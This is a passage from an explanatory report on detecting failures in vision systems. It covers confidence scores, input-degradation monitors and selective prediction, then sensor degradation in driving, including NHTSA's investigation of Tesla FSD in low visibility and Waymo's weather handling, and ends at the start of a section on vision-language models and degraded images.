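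GSHI had a correlation of 0.95 with the detector's accuracy, compared with 0.90 for the detector's own confidence, 0.73 for NIQE, 0.60 for a distance from clean features and 0.59 for BRISQUE. The GSHI figure covers only the seven faults that made the detector fail. The separate correlations for those faults average about 0.83, and the paper doesn't explain how they lead to 0.95, so the advantage over the detector's confidence is doubtful. For defocus blur, which isn't among the seven, GSHI's correlation was −0.91, because the detector's accuracy didn't fall steadily as the blur increased.

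The distance from clean features was the only other measure that gave an early warning, with an average lead of 0.19. The confidence and quality scores gave none at the chosen threshold. However, their scales have no natural equivalent of 0.8, and a stricter threshold might have given an early warning.

Aher also tested the monitor, without further training, on real photographs of fog, rain and snow from the DAWN dataset. It identified the weather with a balanced accuracy of 84.2%, which is good evidence that some of what it learned from artificial faults carries over to real conditions. The test didn't measure how often the monitor would raise a false alarm on a clear day, and no real dataset supplies correct health values to compare the index with.

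The monitor runs at about 440 frames a second on a high-end graphics processor, so speed is unlikely to be an obstacle, but coverage may be. The 12 faults don't include a wiper crossing the view, dead pixels or a misaligned lens, and real driving combines dirt, spray, reflections and blur in ways that the simulation doesn't reproduce. Aher expects the index to be too low on unfamiliar combinations, which is safer than missing a fault, but drivers would learn to ignore the warnings if too many were false.

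## Which approach best predicts a wrong answer?

Among scores that need only one network, output confidence is usually the best predictor of a wrong answer. A good input monitor detects degraded images far better than confidence does, but it is usually worse at predicting errors because the network processes many degraded images correctly and makes mistakes on some sharp ones. Averaging the outputs of several networks tends to predict errors better than a single network's confidence, and combining confidence with a measure of how unusual the input is sometimes helps a little.

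### Selective prediction

In selective prediction, a system answers only when a score reaches a threshold and otherwise abstains, for instance by passing the image to a person. The idea goes back at least to C. K. Chow's 1957 work on character recognition. Any number that tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones can serve as the score, and *Know When to Abstain* (2025) notes that many of the scores in use come from research on OOD detection.

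Coverage is the share of inputs that the system answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Take $N$ images with scores $s_i$, and let $e_i$ be 1 if the network is wrong about image $i$ and 0 if it is right. A threshold $t$ then gives

$$\text{coverage}(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbf{1}[s_i \ge t], \qquad \text{risk}(t) = \frac{\sum_i e_i\,\mathbf{1}[s_i \ge t]}{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[s_i \ge t]}$$

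where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. Plotting risk against coverage for every threshold gives the risk-coverage curve. At full coverage the risk is the network's ordinary error rate. If the score has nothing to do with correctness, the curve is roughly flat, because discarding answers at random doesn't change the error rate.

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares such curves with the best one possible. A perfect score would rank every right answer above every wrong one. For a network with accuracy $a$, the risk would then be 0 up to coverage $a$ and $1 - a/c$ at any higher coverage $c$. A network with 88% accuracy could therefore classify 88% of its images without a mistake.

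The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the average risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. It depends on both the network's accuracy and how well the score ranks its answers, whereas error-detection AUROC measures only the ranking.

### A perfect alarm on 1,000 images

Suppose a camera system processes 1,000 images, of which 200 are degraded. The network is right on 95% of the clean images and 60% of the degraded ones, so it makes 40 errors on clean images and 80 on degraded ones. An alarm flags every degraded image and no clean one, and the system abstains on every flagged image.

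The alarm catches 80 of the 120 errors but also discards 120 right answers. Of the 800 answers that remain, 5% are wrong, down from 12%. A perfect score could have kept 800 answers with no errors.

With a more robust network that is right on 94% of the degraded images, the alarm would detect degradation just as well as before, but it would be nearly useless for deciding which answers to accept.

| | 60% accuracy on degraded images | 94% accuracy on degraded images |
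|---|---|---|
| Errors in all 1,000 answers | 120 | 52 |
| Errors the alarm catches | 80 | 12 |
| Right answers it discards | 120 | 188 |
| Error rate without the alarm | 12% | 5.2% |
| Error rate with the alarm | 5% | 5% |
| Degradation-detection AUROC | 1 | 1 |
| Error-detection AUROC | 0.77 | 0.52 |

If all 1,000 images are degraded, as on a long drive through fog, the alarm flags them all. The system can stop answering or ignore the alarm, but it can't use the alarm to tell which answers are more likely to be wrong. An alarm that also measured severity might help, but Becker and colleagues' monitor doesn't track severity reliably. A detector of corrupted text can also fail to rank a language model's answers by reliability.

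### The FD-Shifts benchmark

Researchers had mostly tested these scores on separate tasks, which made it hard to tell which was best for accepting or rejecting an answer. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) introduced a benchmark called FD-Shifts to compare them on the same task. It included methods from research on detecting misclassified images, detecting OOD images, learning when to abstain, and estimating uncertainty. Every method had to produce a score that separated right answers from wrong ones, whatever caused the errors.

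The test images included ordinary and corrupted images, unfamiliar subtypes of known classes, and classes the network had never seen. An answer about an unseen class always counts as wrong. Some methods change how the network trains, and therefore its accuracy, so Jaeger and colleagues used AURC to judge the network and the score together.

Plain softmax confidence did best overall. OOD scores did better only on new classes that looked very different from the training data. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, a vision transformer's average error rate across coverage levels (AURC) was 6.90% with softmax confidence and 8.34% with the Mahalanobis distance.

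FD-Shifts includes Monte Carlo dropout, but not deep ensembles or image-quality monitors. It is good evidence against using OOD scores to predict errors, but it doesn't show how confidence compares with every kind of warning.

### Later comparisons

One challenge to the result concerned the metric. In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), including three of the four people behind FD-Shifts, argue that AURC gives too much weight to errors with very high confidence. Such an error raises the risk at every level of coverage, and raises it most at low coverage, where few answers are accepted. With 1,000 answers, an error on the most confident one adds about 11 times as much to AURC as an error halfway down the ranking.

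A replacement metric, the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve (AUGRC), divides the number of accepted errors by all the inputs instead of only the accepted ones. An error at the top of the confidence ranking then counts about twice as much as one halfway down. Switching to AUGRC substantially changed the ranking of 13 confidence scores on five of six datasets, so small differences in the original benchmark may not mean much.

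Softmax confidence still did well in later tests that used both metrics. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared 22 scores using the FD-Shifts protocol. Scores based on the output probabilities, including softmax confidence, were the best at detecting errors on ordinary test images for both convolutional networks and vision transformers. Other scores did best on unfamiliar content, and which one did best depended on the network and on how unfamiliar the content was. The comparison did not include corrupted images.

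*Failure detection in medical image classification* (Bernhardt, Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022) similarly found that no score consistently beat softmax confidence at detecting errors.

Another possible warning is disagreement between answers to slightly altered copies of the same image. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, made six small changes to each image, such as a slight rotation or a little blur, and measured how much the network's answer and confidence changed. On clean images, this measure predicted errors less well than softmax confidence in every family of networks they tested. For convolutional networks with frozen features, its AUROC was 0.057 lower and it took 8 to 15 times the computation.

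Their explanation starts from the margin $\gamma$, the gap between the two highest logits. If $\Delta$ is the change in the logits caused by altering the image, the answer can flip only if

$$\gamma \le \sqrt{2}\,\|\Delta\|$$

An answer with a small margin flips easily, but softmax confidence already reflects the margin. The only new information the altered copies can provide is the size of $\Delta$. Among clean images with similar margins, that size predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.515, where chance is 0.5. The consistency score beat the margin on CIFAR-10 images corrupted by noise, but the gain didn't extend to kinds of shift absent from training.

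Deep ensembles have a better record. Rabanser and Papernot tested four methods on CIFAR-100 with three network designs and measured the gap between each risk-coverage curve and the perfect one. Ensembles of five networks narrowed the gap most. Temperature scaling improved calibration but left the gap almost unchanged, as expected, since it barely reorders the answers. Ovadia and colleagues had already found that ensembles were the most accurate method under corruption. These results mainly support averaging the networks' predictions. They don't show that disagreement between networks is a good predictor of errors on its own.

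Abstaining also works less well on corrupted images. In tests on CIFAR-10, the gap between the real curve and the perfect one grew as the corruption became more severe. Rabanser and Papernot therefore advise engineers to pair abstention with safeguards that detect distribution shift, or with a score that still ranks answers well under shift.

### Detecting bad input and detecting errors

These results don't conflict with the success of input monitors. The monitor built by Becker and colleagues detected mild degradation far better than the object detector's confidence did. But if mild blur rarely changes the answer, it shouldn't lower confidence much. A score that doesn't respond to harmless blur will do badly on a test of degradation detection but may predict errors very well. Becker and colleagues state that their goal is "not to predict per-instance correctness".

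A score that improves at detecting unfamiliar content can even become worse at detecting errors. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, explain that tests of OOD detection count every familiar image as one to accept, even if the network misclassifies it. A score can therefore improve on these tests by rating difficult familiar images as more trustworthy, although the network makes many of its mistakes on those images.

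The energy score is computed from the logits without the softmax. In tests on a ResNet-50 trained on 200 ImageNet classes, it separated unfamiliar images from correctly classified ones slightly better than softmax confidence did, with an average AUROC of 0.921 against 0.910. But it was much worse than softmax confidence at separating the network's errors from its right answers, at 0.821 against 0.904. Two scores based only on the features did slightly worse than chance on the errors, at about 0.48.

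Bernhardt and colleagues also found that better OOD detection doesn't necessarily bring better error detection in classifiers. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that scores for unfamiliar input varied widely in how well they predicted failures in robots. A likely reason is that successful runs can look unfamiliar too.

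### Combining confidence with an input score

If the two kinds of score carry different information, a combination should beat either alone. Xia and Bouganis proposed a formula for this called SIRC, short for softmax information retaining combination:

$$C = -(1 - S_1)\bigl(1 + e^{-b(S_2 - a)}\bigr)$$

Here $S_1$ is the softmax confidence and $S_2$ is a feature score that tends to be lower for unfamiliar images. The constant $a$ is three standard deviations below the average of $S_2$ on familiar images, and $b$ is 1 divided by that standard deviation.

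For an image with an average $S_2$, the second bracket is $1 + e^{-3} \approx 1.05$, so the ranking follows confidence almost exactly. For an image six standard deviations below the average, the bracket is $1 + e^{3} \approx 21$. An answer with confidence 0.9 on that image scores about −2.1, which ranks it below an answer with confidence 0.5 on an average image, at about −0.52. But an answer with confidence 0.9999 on the same unusual image scores only about −0.002 and stays near the top. SIRC can therefore do little about errors that the network makes with near certainty.

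In the tests with ResNet-50, adding a feature score to softmax confidence raised the average AUROC on unfamiliar images from 0.910 to 0.926 and lowered the AUROC on the network's own errors by less than 0.002. On images of random pixels, the AUROC rose from 0.893 to 0.982.

Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, designed a combination called CANARY specifically for predicting errors. It removes the 512 directions in which the training features vary most and looks at what remains. It then measures how far this remainder lies from the remainders of training images in the predicted class. Finally, it converts both this distance and the softmax confidence into percentiles among correctly classified images, $s_r$ and $s_m$, and combines them:

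$$S = w \ln s_m + (1-w) \ln s_r$$

Shin and Kim chose the weight $w$ for each network using only clean validation images. It ranged from 0.95 for networks whose confidence ranked answers well to 0.70 for a network whose confidence ranked them less well.

They tested each network on 77 sets of shifted images: 75 corrupted copies of ImageNet and two collections of unusual pictures of familiar objects. The table gives the average error-detection AUROC for three of the five main networks.

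| Score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.8537 | 0.8531 | 0.8318 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.4231 | 0.8070 | 0.7756 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.4939 | 0.5251 | 0.6837 |
| SIRC with a feature residual | 0.8471 | 0.8533 | 0.8317 |
| CANARY | 0.8545 | 0.8576 | 0.8406 |

Across all five networks, CANARY matched or beat softmax confidence on 379 of 385 test sets and never lost by more than 0.0002, but its average gain in the table is less than 0.01. SIRC was less consistent on these tests and lost by up to 0.039, although Xia and Bouganis designed it for streams that include unfamiliar classes.

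Shin and Kim attribute the small gains to redundancy, because most feature distances measure how clearly an image belongs to one class, and softmax confidence already contains that information. Comparing an image's features with those of its predicted class, instead of the whole training set, raised a feature score's AUROC by 5.6 points when the score was used alone, but by only about 0.2 points when it was combined with softmax confidence. CANARY also misses images that look typical of the wrong class in every respect, such as the foggy post that looks like a pedestrian.

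A badly chosen combination of signals can be worse than softmax confidence alone. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) trained a small model to predict errors on clean CIFAR-10 images from softmax confidence, entropy and a simple feature distance. Its AUROC was 0.881, compared with 0.923 for softmax confidence. The result comes from one network trained once, so it is weak evidence about combinations in general.

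Gogulapati also measured how many answers each score could accept with a statistical guarantee that at most 5% of them were wrong. With 1,000 labelled images for setting the threshold, entropy accepted 85% of the test images and the three-part combination 81%. With 250 labelled images, the combination couldn't meet the guarantee at all. The test corrected for 315 candidate rules, so even a threshold with no errors needed at least 171 accepted images to pass. The guarantee assumes that future images come from the same distribution as the labelled ones, so it wouldn't hold in unexpected fog.

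None of these three combinations includes a monitor trained on degradations. Gorbett and Blanchard (2022) come closer in *Utilizing Network Features To Detect Erroneous Inputs*, where they trained a linear classifier on a network's hidden features and softmax outputs to detect corrupted, unfamiliar, misclassified and deliberately manipulated images. The classifier's AUROC was 0.973 on CIFAR-10 and 0.941 on ImageNet. Those figures combine all four problems, so they don't measure how well it would separate right from wrong answers among corrupted images.

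The tests by Shin and Kim couldn't show the full value of a degradation alarm. A real camera may deliver both clean and degraded images in the same hour, but each corrupted set contains one type of corruption at one severity, so an alarm's ability to tell degraded images from clean ones wouldn't improve its score.

When inputs include both clean and degraded images, an alarm adds information beyond the system's confidence if the system is wrong more often on degraded images than on clean ones with the same confidence. This is probably common, since corruption tends to lower accuracy more than confidence. An engineer could then require higher confidence for any image the alarm flags.

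In the earlier example of 1,000 images, with 60% accuracy on the degraded ones, suppose the network is right on 95 of the 100 degraded images where it is most confident and on 25 of the other 100. Suppose also that it makes 25 errors on the 100 clean images where it is least confident. Rejecting those 100 clean images and the less confident half of the degraded ones discards 200 answers, as many as the alarm alone did. But it catches 100 errors instead of 80, and 2.5% of the accepted answers are wrong instead of 5%.

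A single confidence threshold would lead to the same choices as separate thresholds for clean and degraded images if a given confidence meant the same chance of error on both. If it doesn't, the engineer needs the alarm to identify degraded images and some labelled examples of them to set the second threshold. The uncertainty wrappers that Gerber and colleagues described use such data similarly.

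### The approaches side by side

| Approach | What it senses | What it misses | Cost | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output confidence | A close contest between labels | Confident errors; degradation that leaves the logits far apart | Almost none | Labelled images to set a threshold |
| Ensemble | Differences between networks, and uncertainty in their average | Errors that all members share | One pass and one training run per member | The usual training data |
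| Feature distance | Features unlike those of the training images | Unfamiliar content with familiar features; most ordinary errors | One distance calculation, plus stored statistics or features | Training images |
| Degradation monitor | Blur, noise and similar faults | Errors on sharp images; unfamiliar content; some new faults | A small extra network | Clean images and artificial degradations |
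| Confidence with a feature score | Close contests and unusual features | Confident errors on images with typical features | For CANARY, about 50 microseconds per image and 0.6 GB of stored features | Training images and labelled validation images |
| Confidence with a degradation alarm | Close contests, judged more strictly on bad images | Confident errors on sharp images | The monitor's cost | Labelled images, both clean and degraded |

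## What happens when a vehicle's sensors degrade on the road?

When a vehicle's sensors degrade, its software has to detect the problem, and then the software or the driver has to react before the car reaches whatever the sensors missed. Most tests of input monitors score images one at a time and don't measure timing. On a motorway, a correct alarm that comes a second late can be useless. Cars can also carry several kinds of sensor, which fail in different ways and can be used to check each other.

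### How each sensor fails

A camera records visible light. In low sun, the pixels that face the sun fill up and stop recording detail, while light scattered by the lens and windscreen spreads a haze over the rest of the image. Fog and airborne dust remove contrast gradually with distance. If an object has contrast $C_0$ up close, its contrast at distance $d$ is roughly

$$C(d) = C_0\, e^{-3d/V}$$

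where $V$ is the visibility, the distance at which about 5% of the contrast remains. With a visibility of 100 metres, a car 50 metres ahead keeps 22% of its contrast and a car 100 metres ahead keeps 5%. The road just in front can therefore look fine when the part that matters most at high speed has disappeared.

Lidar measures distance by timing the reflections of laser pulses, so its light crosses the fog twice. If the fog scatters laser light about as strongly as visible light, the reflection from 50 metres away has 5% of its clear-weather strength, and the one from 100 metres has 0.25%. Droplets near the car also reflect the pulses and create false points. But lidar supplies its own light, so it works in the dark. Fortune's *Tesla rivals joust over how to put self-driving cars on the road* (2016) reported that cameras do badly in the dark and in bright light, while lidar is less effective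 in fog, rain and snow.

Automotive radar uses waves about 4 millimetres long, hundreds of times the size of a typical fog droplet, so fog and dust hardly affect it. But its picture is coarse, and it may not separate a stopped car from a bridge or sign behind it. A thermal camera records the heat objects give off, so it doesn't need light. However, a pedestrian can blend into the background on a hot day, when the road is about as warm as the person's skin and clothes.

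| Sensor | Low sun | Fog and dust | Dirt, ice or water on the cover | Heat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Saturated pixels, washed-out contrast | Distant objects fade first | Smears that stay put while the scene moves | More noise; focus can drift |
| Thermal camera | Little effect unless the sun is in view | Thin haze passes, dense fog doesn't | Water and ice block the radiation | People blend into warm backgrounds |
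| Lidar | More background noise, shorter range | Weak reflections and false points | Missing parts of the scene | Weaker laser, or a shutdown |
| Radar | None | Very little | Wet snow, ice or mud weakens the signal | Measurements can drift |

### Why gradual loss is harder to catch than a dead sensor

A dead camera stops sending images. At 30 frames per second, a new frame is due every 33 milliseconds, so a simple timer can signal the failure after three missed frames, or a tenth of a second, without analyzing the images.

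A camera with a dirty lens keeps sending frames on time and in the right format. Suppose dirt removes 1% of the remaining contrast every minute. The loss from one frame to the next is about 0.0006%, too small to distinguish from ordinary noise by comparing neighbouring frames. After an hour, 45% of the contrast is gone. A comparison with a clean reference would show a loss that large, but ordinary scenes also differ in contrast. Automatic exposure and contrast correction can also hide some of the loss.

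Cleaning systems cannot reach some faults. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* describes condensation that forms between a Tesla camera's lens and its outer cover in cold or humid weather, and says the car sometimes fails to detect it. Electrek, a trade outlet openly critical of Tesla's camera-only design, gives no figures for how often this happens.

### The investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving

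Full Self-Driving (FSD) is an option on Tesla cars that steers, accelerates and brakes under the driver's constant supervision. In May 2021, Tesla announced that it would remove radar from its US-built Model 3 and Model Y cars and rely on cameras. IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving* called the move controversial because a single type of sensor has no backup. During this transition, Tesla developed a degradation detection system and sent it to cars as a software update. This input monitor is meant to detect when the cameras can't see well enough and to warn the driver.

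The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system on October 17, 2024. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes in which a Tesla with FSD engaged had entered an area where conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust reduced visibility. In one of them, the car killed a pedestrian. Fortune's *Fog, dust and sun glare are causing Tesla crashes* (2024) places that crash in Rimrock, Arizona. Landymore's *Leaked DMs Show Elon Musk Blatantly Lying About Self-Driving Safety* reports that the victim was a 71-year-old woman who had stepped out of her car to help direct traffic around an earlier crash, and that the setting sun had partly blinded the Tesla's camera.

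On March 18, 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, usually its last step before closing a case or seeking a recall. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) estimates that the analysis covers 3,203,754 vehicles, up from about 2.4 million in 2024. It lists nine crashes, which killed one person and injured another, and six more recent incidents that may be related.

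The investigation is still open, and NHTSA has not found a defect in the cars. Electrek reports that the agency typically finishes an engineering analysis within 18 months, which would mean by September 2027.

The alleged defect has become more specific, and the case is now mainly about whether the car can detect when its cameras aren't working well. In 2024 NHTSA described the alleged defect as a failure of the system's engineering controls to react appropriately to poor visibility. Since 2026 the agency has described it as a failure of the degradation detection system to detect a degraded state and warn the driver appropriately.

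In the crashes that NHTSA has reviewed, Tesla's FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. NHTSA learned of more crashes in similar conditions from Tesla's answers, and in each of those FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Tesla began developing an update to the detector on June 28, 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023 to NHTSA. Tesla concluded that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if it had been installed. It might not have prevented those three, and Tesla's analysis suggests that it would have made no difference to the other six. In March 2026 NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

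The nine crashes are reasonable grounds for suspicion, but they can't show how often the detector fails. An investigation that starts from crashes leaves out every drive on which the system noticed the glare and the driver took over. NHTSA also hasn't published how many miles FSD has driven in fog, so nobody outside Tesla can work out a crash rate. The count may also be too low. In its closing summary of the preliminary phase, published under the same title on the day of the upgrade, NHTSA said that gaps in Tesla's data and labelling prevented the company from identifying crashes consistently, which could have led to under-reporting.

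On July 2, 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 further requests. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks for the detector's true and false positives and negatives, which would show how often it misses bad conditions in Tesla's own tests. It also asks how many of the detector's training images show fog, glare or airborne dust.

Another request concerns an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA thinks is relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras. According to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026), the document almost certainly shows radar catching hazards that cameras miss. That may be right, but the contents are not public, and the title alone is weak evidence.

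Tesla's answers were due on August 12. Tesla asked for more time on eight of the requests, and NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline for those to September 23. The eight include the requests for details of each crash and for the material on "Radar Saves Us". As of early December 2026, neither Tesla's answers nor a decision by NHTSA appears to be public.

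### From the first glare to the handover

A warning can arrive late for several reasons, and the July letter separates them. For each kind of poor visibility that makes FSD hand control back to the driver, NHTSA asks how long these steps take:

1. The condition comes into view, and the system recognizes it.
2. The system decides whether to stay engaged.
3. The system alerts the driver.
4. The system disengages.

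NHTSA measures the alert's delay from when FSD recognizes a condition, so steps 2 and 3 may overlap. It also asks whether the car brakes, slows or steers before or as FSD disengages, which conditions FSD recognizes but keeps driving in, and which it can't recognize.

Suppose a car travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h, or 67 mph) drives into glare 200 metres behind a line of stopped traffic. The system needs 2 seconds to recognize the glare and another half second to alert the driver, who takes 2 seconds to understand the situation and brake. If the brakes slow the car at 7 metres per second squared, the distance it covers is

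$$\underbrace{30 \times (2 + 0.5 + 2)}_{\text{before braking}} + \underbrace{\frac{30^2}{2 \times 7}}_{\text{braking}} \approx 135 + 64 = 199 \text{ metres}$$

The car stops about a metre short of the traffic. If recognition takes 3 seconds instead of 2, the car has 35 metres left when the driver brakes, and it hits the traffic at about 73 km/h. If the alert comes one second before impact, the car hits the traffic before this driver brakes.

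These are round numbers, and a driver watching the road may brake without any alert, which is how a supervised system is meant to work. But NHTSA writes that the circumstances of the nine crashes suggest the drivers may not have known that FSD was impaired, or that they had to avoid the hazard themselves. It also asks Tesla to account for its advertising, including a post that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". In another letter in the same case, NHTSA expressed concern that one function might encourage drowsy drivers to turn FSD on and rely on it too much.

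Recognition is slow partly because engineers want to avoid false alarms. If a monitor like the one Becker and colleagues built has to flag 15 frames in a row before it alerts the driver, that takes half a second at 30 frames per second, during which the vehicle in the example travels 15 metres. A higher alarm threshold similarly delays the alert. NHTSA asks Tesla what it changed to reduce false detections and needless braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes made the system miss more real cases.

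A prompt alert can still fail if the driver doesn't notice it. In 2024 Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Tesla may have wanted to spare drivers needless alarms, but a driver who has looked away from the screen seems less likely to notice a silent yellow message. NHTSA has asked for the studies behind the decision.

### Tesla's answer on glare and fog

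Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, denies that glare blinds the company's cameras. An analyst asked him about sun glare, fog and dust on a call with investors in April 2025, transcribed in Rev's *Tesla Q1 2025 Earnings Call*. Musk replied that the image signal processor, which normally turns a camera's measurements into a picture, washes out the image when the camera points at the sun. He said Tesla's software skips this step and works from a "direct photon count", so the car can drive almost straight at the sun. He added that in fog the system probably sees slightly better than the average person.

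The argument is plausible for losses that happen during processing. A pixel that collects 10,000 photons has a random error of about 100, or 1%, so its raw count can preserve a 3% or 4% difference in brightness that an ordinary picture might flatten. Raw counts can also preserve faint outlines in fog. But if the sun has saturated a pixel, its raw count holds no more detail than the finished picture. Raw counts also can't restore light that dirt has blocked, or contrast that fog has pushed below the noise.

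Musk gave no test results on the call. NHTSA has since asked for them, along with a list of the cars that have the feature and Tesla's view on whether it would have helped in each crash.

Even if the feature works as Musk described, it doesn't resolve the alleged defect. A camera that works in more glare will need fewer warnings, but the car still has to detect when glare is too strong for the camera. Engineers who trust the camera more may also set the warning to trigger later. NHTSA asks whether Tesla adjusted the detector's thresholds because of photon counting.

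Tesla's broader case for using cameras alone rests partly on cost. Musk estimated on the same call that a Tesla costs 20% to 25% as much as a car from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, which uses radar and lidar as well as cameras. Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan* is more cautious. It says that the exact figures are secret, but that cameras are certainly cheaper than lidar and the saving matters to a company that wants to build millions of vehicles. Supporters of cameras also argue that people drive by sight, so a good enough AI should be able to.

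Musk's safety argument is that extra sensors cause confusion. *Tesla all in for computer vision* quotes him asking in 2021 which sensor to believe when radar and vision disagree. In August 2025, he said that this ambiguity increases risk and that Tesla had turned off its radars to make the cars safer. In private messages from 2021 that Electrek published, he granted that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but said that no such radar existed and that ordinary radar by then added more noise than information. The messages are consistent with his public case against the radar Tesla had in 2021, but not with a general claim that a second kind of sensor makes a car less safe.

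### Comparing sensors with each other

Disagreement between sensors is also a way to find faults. Suppose radar puts the car ahead at distance $r$ and the camera puts it at $c$, with typical errors $\sigma_r$ and $\sigma_c$. If both sensors are working and their errors are independent, the score

$$z = \frac{|r - c|}{\sqrt{\sigma_r^2 + \sigma_c^2}}$$

should rarely exceed 3. With typical errors of 0.5 metres for the radar and 3 metres for the camera, readings of 60 and 66 metres give a score of 2, which is nothing unusual. Readings of 60 and 80 metres give 6.6, so at least one sensor is probably wrong, or they are measuring different objects. The check doesn't need training images of fog or dirt. It could catch a lens that has slowly drifted out of focus, because the radar gives it a reference that hasn't drifted too.

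When sensors disagree only slightly, the system can combine their readings instead of choosing one. Amir Husain, an AI entrepreneur whom Landymore quotes, replied to Musk that combining sensors gives a better estimate than any one of them can. This holds for the standard method, which weights each reading by $1/\sigma^2$. It combines readings of 60 and 66 metres into an estimate of 60.2 metres, with a typical error slightly below the radar's.

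Musk's question is harder when the sensors disagree about whether anything is there at all. Suppose that before either sensor reports, there is a 1% chance that a stopped car blocks the lane. The radar reports an obstacle for 95% of stopped cars, but also for 5% of clear lanes, because of bridges and signs. The camera reports a clear lane. In good light it misses 1% of stopped cars and is right about 99% of clear lanes. If the two sensors make their errors independently, the odds that a car is there are

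$$\frac{0.01}{0.99} \times \frac{0.95}{0.05} \times \frac{0.01}{0.99} \approx 0.002$$

That is a probability of about 0.2%, and a car that braked hard at that probability would often brake for bridges. If glare makes the camera miss 60% of stopped cars, the last factor becomes 0.60/0.99 and the probability rises to about 10%, which is enough reason to slow down. The sensor readings are the same in both cases. Which sensor to believe depends on the camera's condition, so a car that combines sensors also needs a degradation monitor and measurements of how often each sensor fails in conditions such as glare and fog.

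Some systems estimate sensor reliability inside the fusion network. *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (2026) describes a driving network that predicts its own variance and uses that prediction to guide how it combines sensors. This can work only if the predicted variance rises when a sensor gets worse. If it stayed low in fog, the network would keep giving the camera too much weight.

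Cross-checks fail when the same weather affects several sensors. In dense fog, the camera and the lidar may both show an empty road while the radar detects a car. A simple majority vote then rejects the radar's correct reading. If wet snow also covers the radar, all three sensors show an empty road and the cross-check finds no disagreement. Cross-checks also can't cover information that only one sensor provides, such as the colour of a traffic light, which radar can't measure.

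A car with only cameras can still compare images from different cameras, or current images with earlier ones. If two cameras cover the same area, a smear on one lens will make their images differ, although fog will affect both alike. A vehicle that was 40 metres ahead a moment ago and hasn't changed lanes shouldn't vanish, so losing track of it is a reason to suspect the camera. The second comparison might have helped in the crashes where FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead, but not in those where it never detected one.

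### Waymo's account of its own system

Waymo combines all three sensors, which complement each other in bad weather, according to its company blog post *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025). The post says that an automatic system with heating elements keeps the sensors clean, so a car can keep driving without having to pull over. It also says that the software distinguishes snow, slush, ice and normal road surface, and that the car adjusts its speed, acceleration and braking when it detects low traction.

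Waymo also says that each car gathers weather data and shares it with the rest of the fleet in the city. If one car reports fog, another car two kilometres behind it could have more than a minute at motorway speed to slow down or choose another route before the fog affects its own sensors. Sharing wouldn't help with a dirty lens, which affects only one car.

Waymo decides when its cars may operate based on local conditions, so some of the protection comes from not driving in the worst weather. That option matters more for Waymo than for Tesla's FSD because a robotaxi has no driver to take over. The post is promotional and doesn't give rates for missed faults or false alarms, explain how a car detects a degraded sensor, or provide a crash record in fog or glare to compare with the nine Tesla crashes.

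## Do vision-language models notice missing or degraded images?

Vision-language models often fail to notice missing or degraded images. Their confidence hardly changes when a photograph is too dark to make out, and many describe an image even when they receive none. They do better with moderate damage, and better still when the prompt or training makes checking the image part of the task.

Vision-language models can give warnings that a classifier can't. A user can ask how sure the model is and will usually get a number, called its verbalized confidence. The model can also write that the picture is too blurred or that no picture arrived, while a classifier has to pick one of its labels. But a vision-language model also takes a question as input, and the wording can reveal the answer. Asking what colour the banana is will probably get "yellow" with or without a photograph, so a right answer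 doesn't prove that the model used the image.

### Stated confidence and token probability

A vision-language model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and assigns a probability to every token it could write next. The probabilities of the tokens it did write are therefore a second measure of its confidence, which doesn't depend on any number it states. Ferdous averaged them over the $T$ tokens of the answer:

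$$c = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before it, and $x$ is the image and question together. The average can hide uncertainty about a single token. If a model gives "spring" a probability of 0.6 and then "rolls" 0.99, the average is about 0.80, but the probability of the whole answer is 0.59.

Ferdous compared the two measures on the multiple-choice food test, which used 100 photographs, with Qwen2-VL and SmolVLM. Each model has about 2 billion parameters and can run on an ordinary graphics card. The six degradations were JPEG compression, motion blur, low light, glare, rotation, and shrinking the image before enlarging it again. Ferdous applied each at three severities and also tested the clean photographs, which gave 19 conditions and 3,800 answers across the two models.

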